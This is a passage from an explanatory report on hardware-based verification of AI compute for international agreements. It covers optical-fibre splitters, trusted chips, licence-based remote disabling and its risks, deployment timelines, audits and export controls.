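The prover worries that the verifier's computer will send out secrets along with the result. A splitter on the outgoing optical fibre gives the prover an identical copy of everything sent, and the prover's equipment re-sends the signal with new timing to remove any hidden message. The verifier worries that this equipment will alter the result, so another splitter returns a copy to the verifier. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but the simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine with a microscope.

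Cankaya would trust a chip only if the side relying on it had made and assembled it at home. Most countries have no suitable factories, so their regulators would have to borrow an ally's chips and accept the ally's word. The computers in the room also have to be fast enough to repeat AI work, and fast processors have many weaknesses. Cankaya proposes putting each side's fast processors under the control of a small, simple device that is easier to secure.

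It is less clear what to do when the two computers disagree. The cause could be cheating, a programming error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If the prover can always blame a malfunction, it can cheat with little risk, but treating every malfunction as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Someone could even rig a computer to leak information through deliberate failures, one bit at a time. Cankaya wants both sides to study typical errors beforehand, set a limit on faults, and agree on how much more the prover must disclose as an investigation proceeds. The draft leaves the investigation itself to politics.

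Nobody has built the whole system. It would also need guards and cameras for as long as it ran.

### Spying and switching off

The prover also has reasons to distrust verification hardware. A device that can read an accelerator's memory could leak the model's weights, and one that can halt forbidden runs could also halt permitted ones. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They propose limiting verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months.

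Some designs give the verifier more information than it needs. When Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processors set up encrypted links between chips, they can ask an outside authority for permission and for the other chips' keys, or look up the keys in a table stored locally. Using the outside authority shows the verifier the layout of every cluster before work starts, while using the local table keeps the layout private to the developer unless the verifier later inspects the logs. The local table would be enough for checking past runs.

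Petrie and Aarne want accelerators to need periodic licence renewals, partly so that owners can't ignore new rules. Each licence would name the oldest firmware version still allowed, so if licences lasted three months, an owner could put off an update for three months at most. But whoever issues the licences could remotely disable every chip by withholding them, and a foreign owner would see that power as a weapon.

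Several safeguards could reduce the danger. Licences could arrive through a one-way link that can't carry data out. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Petrie and Aarne add that a chip with no licence should keep running at a reduced speed that nobody could take away. The right speed is hard to choose, because too high a speed would make the licence pointless and too low a speed would be little better than a shutdown. If someone found a security flaw in the code for this reduced-speed mode, the signers couldn't fix it without the owner's help.

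The simplest safeguard is to leave out the off-switch. Evidence about past training requires a chip to record and sign, and a monitor that can't control the accelerator can't disable it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think the technology's most distinctive advantages are in international governance, partly because it could also support promises about future behaviour. Those promises require control over the chip, so two rivals might find it easier to agree on evidence first.

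### How long each route would take

Petrie and Aarne hoped in 2025 that guarantee processors would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Hardware built into accelerators can no longer meet that date, since they estimate that accelerators with this hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier training.

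| Route | Time | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Available now on a small scale | The developer | Weak against an owner who tampers with the server |
| Monitors on the data centre's cables | Weeks or months is the goal | The data centre's operator and both states | No full system exists, and guards have to watch it |
| New firmware on existing chips | 2–4 years if it fits in easily | The company that signs the firmware | Outsiders can't easily check a secret chip |
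| Added hardware, such as a new network card | 2–4 years if it fits in easily | The data centre's operator | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Hardware built into the accelerator | 3.7–7.9 years | The accelerator's maker | Absent from chips already sold |

The long estimate assumes that the total stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. Old chips would stay important for longer if that growth slowed, or if better algorithms let developers train strong models on fewer chips, as Kaplan describes at Anthropic.

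The firmware and added-hardware routes depend on research that mostly hasn't been done. Petrie and Aarne's plan for outside engineers covers a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, a log of computations and automatic checks of that log. Their estimates for these parts total at least 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them, and they put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. That is a small fraction of the cost of a frontier data centre, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting chip makers and data-centre operators to cooperate.

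*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic. It says states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that checking rules on AI development in data centres looks possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. Those checks would require special-purpose monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides have verified.

Ansari points out that the tools most needed for a treaty, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, are also the least mature. Governments also have a reason not to wait, because they can influence chip design most easily while only a few companies make advanced chips. Ansari thinks that period may last only about as long as it takes to develop the tools.

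### Who asks for hardware evidence

The laws that set compute thresholds give developers little reason to produce such evidence, because regulators rely on the figures that developers report. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, also covered clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Ansari takes the order as proof that governments can run a reporting system, though nobody tested whether the system would still work if a company lied.

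This evidence is more likely to come into use through audits. Illinois's law on frontier models includes audit duties, and developers made commitments about auditors under the White House accord of September 2026. An auditor can do a good deal without signed reports, as METR did with Anthropic's internal data. But an auditor who accepted a training certificate for some questions would need to see fewer of the developer's secrets, which could appeal to developers. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, says that nobody can currently make verifiable claims about how they trained a model without giving full access to it. IFP expects that more trustworthy claims would help companies sell AI for critical uses.

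Export controls could also create demand for verification features. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and other countries, but Ansari notes that the controls provide no way to check what a buyer does with a chip after the sale. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how exported chips were used, the government might be able to replace some blanket bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. NVIDIA would then have a commercial reason to add these features. But foreign buyers would have to accept a monitor designed in the United States, which again raises the fear of spying.

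Any rule that requires hardware evidence has to apply before training begins, because a developer that trained a model without attestation can't give an auditor signed records of the run afterward.
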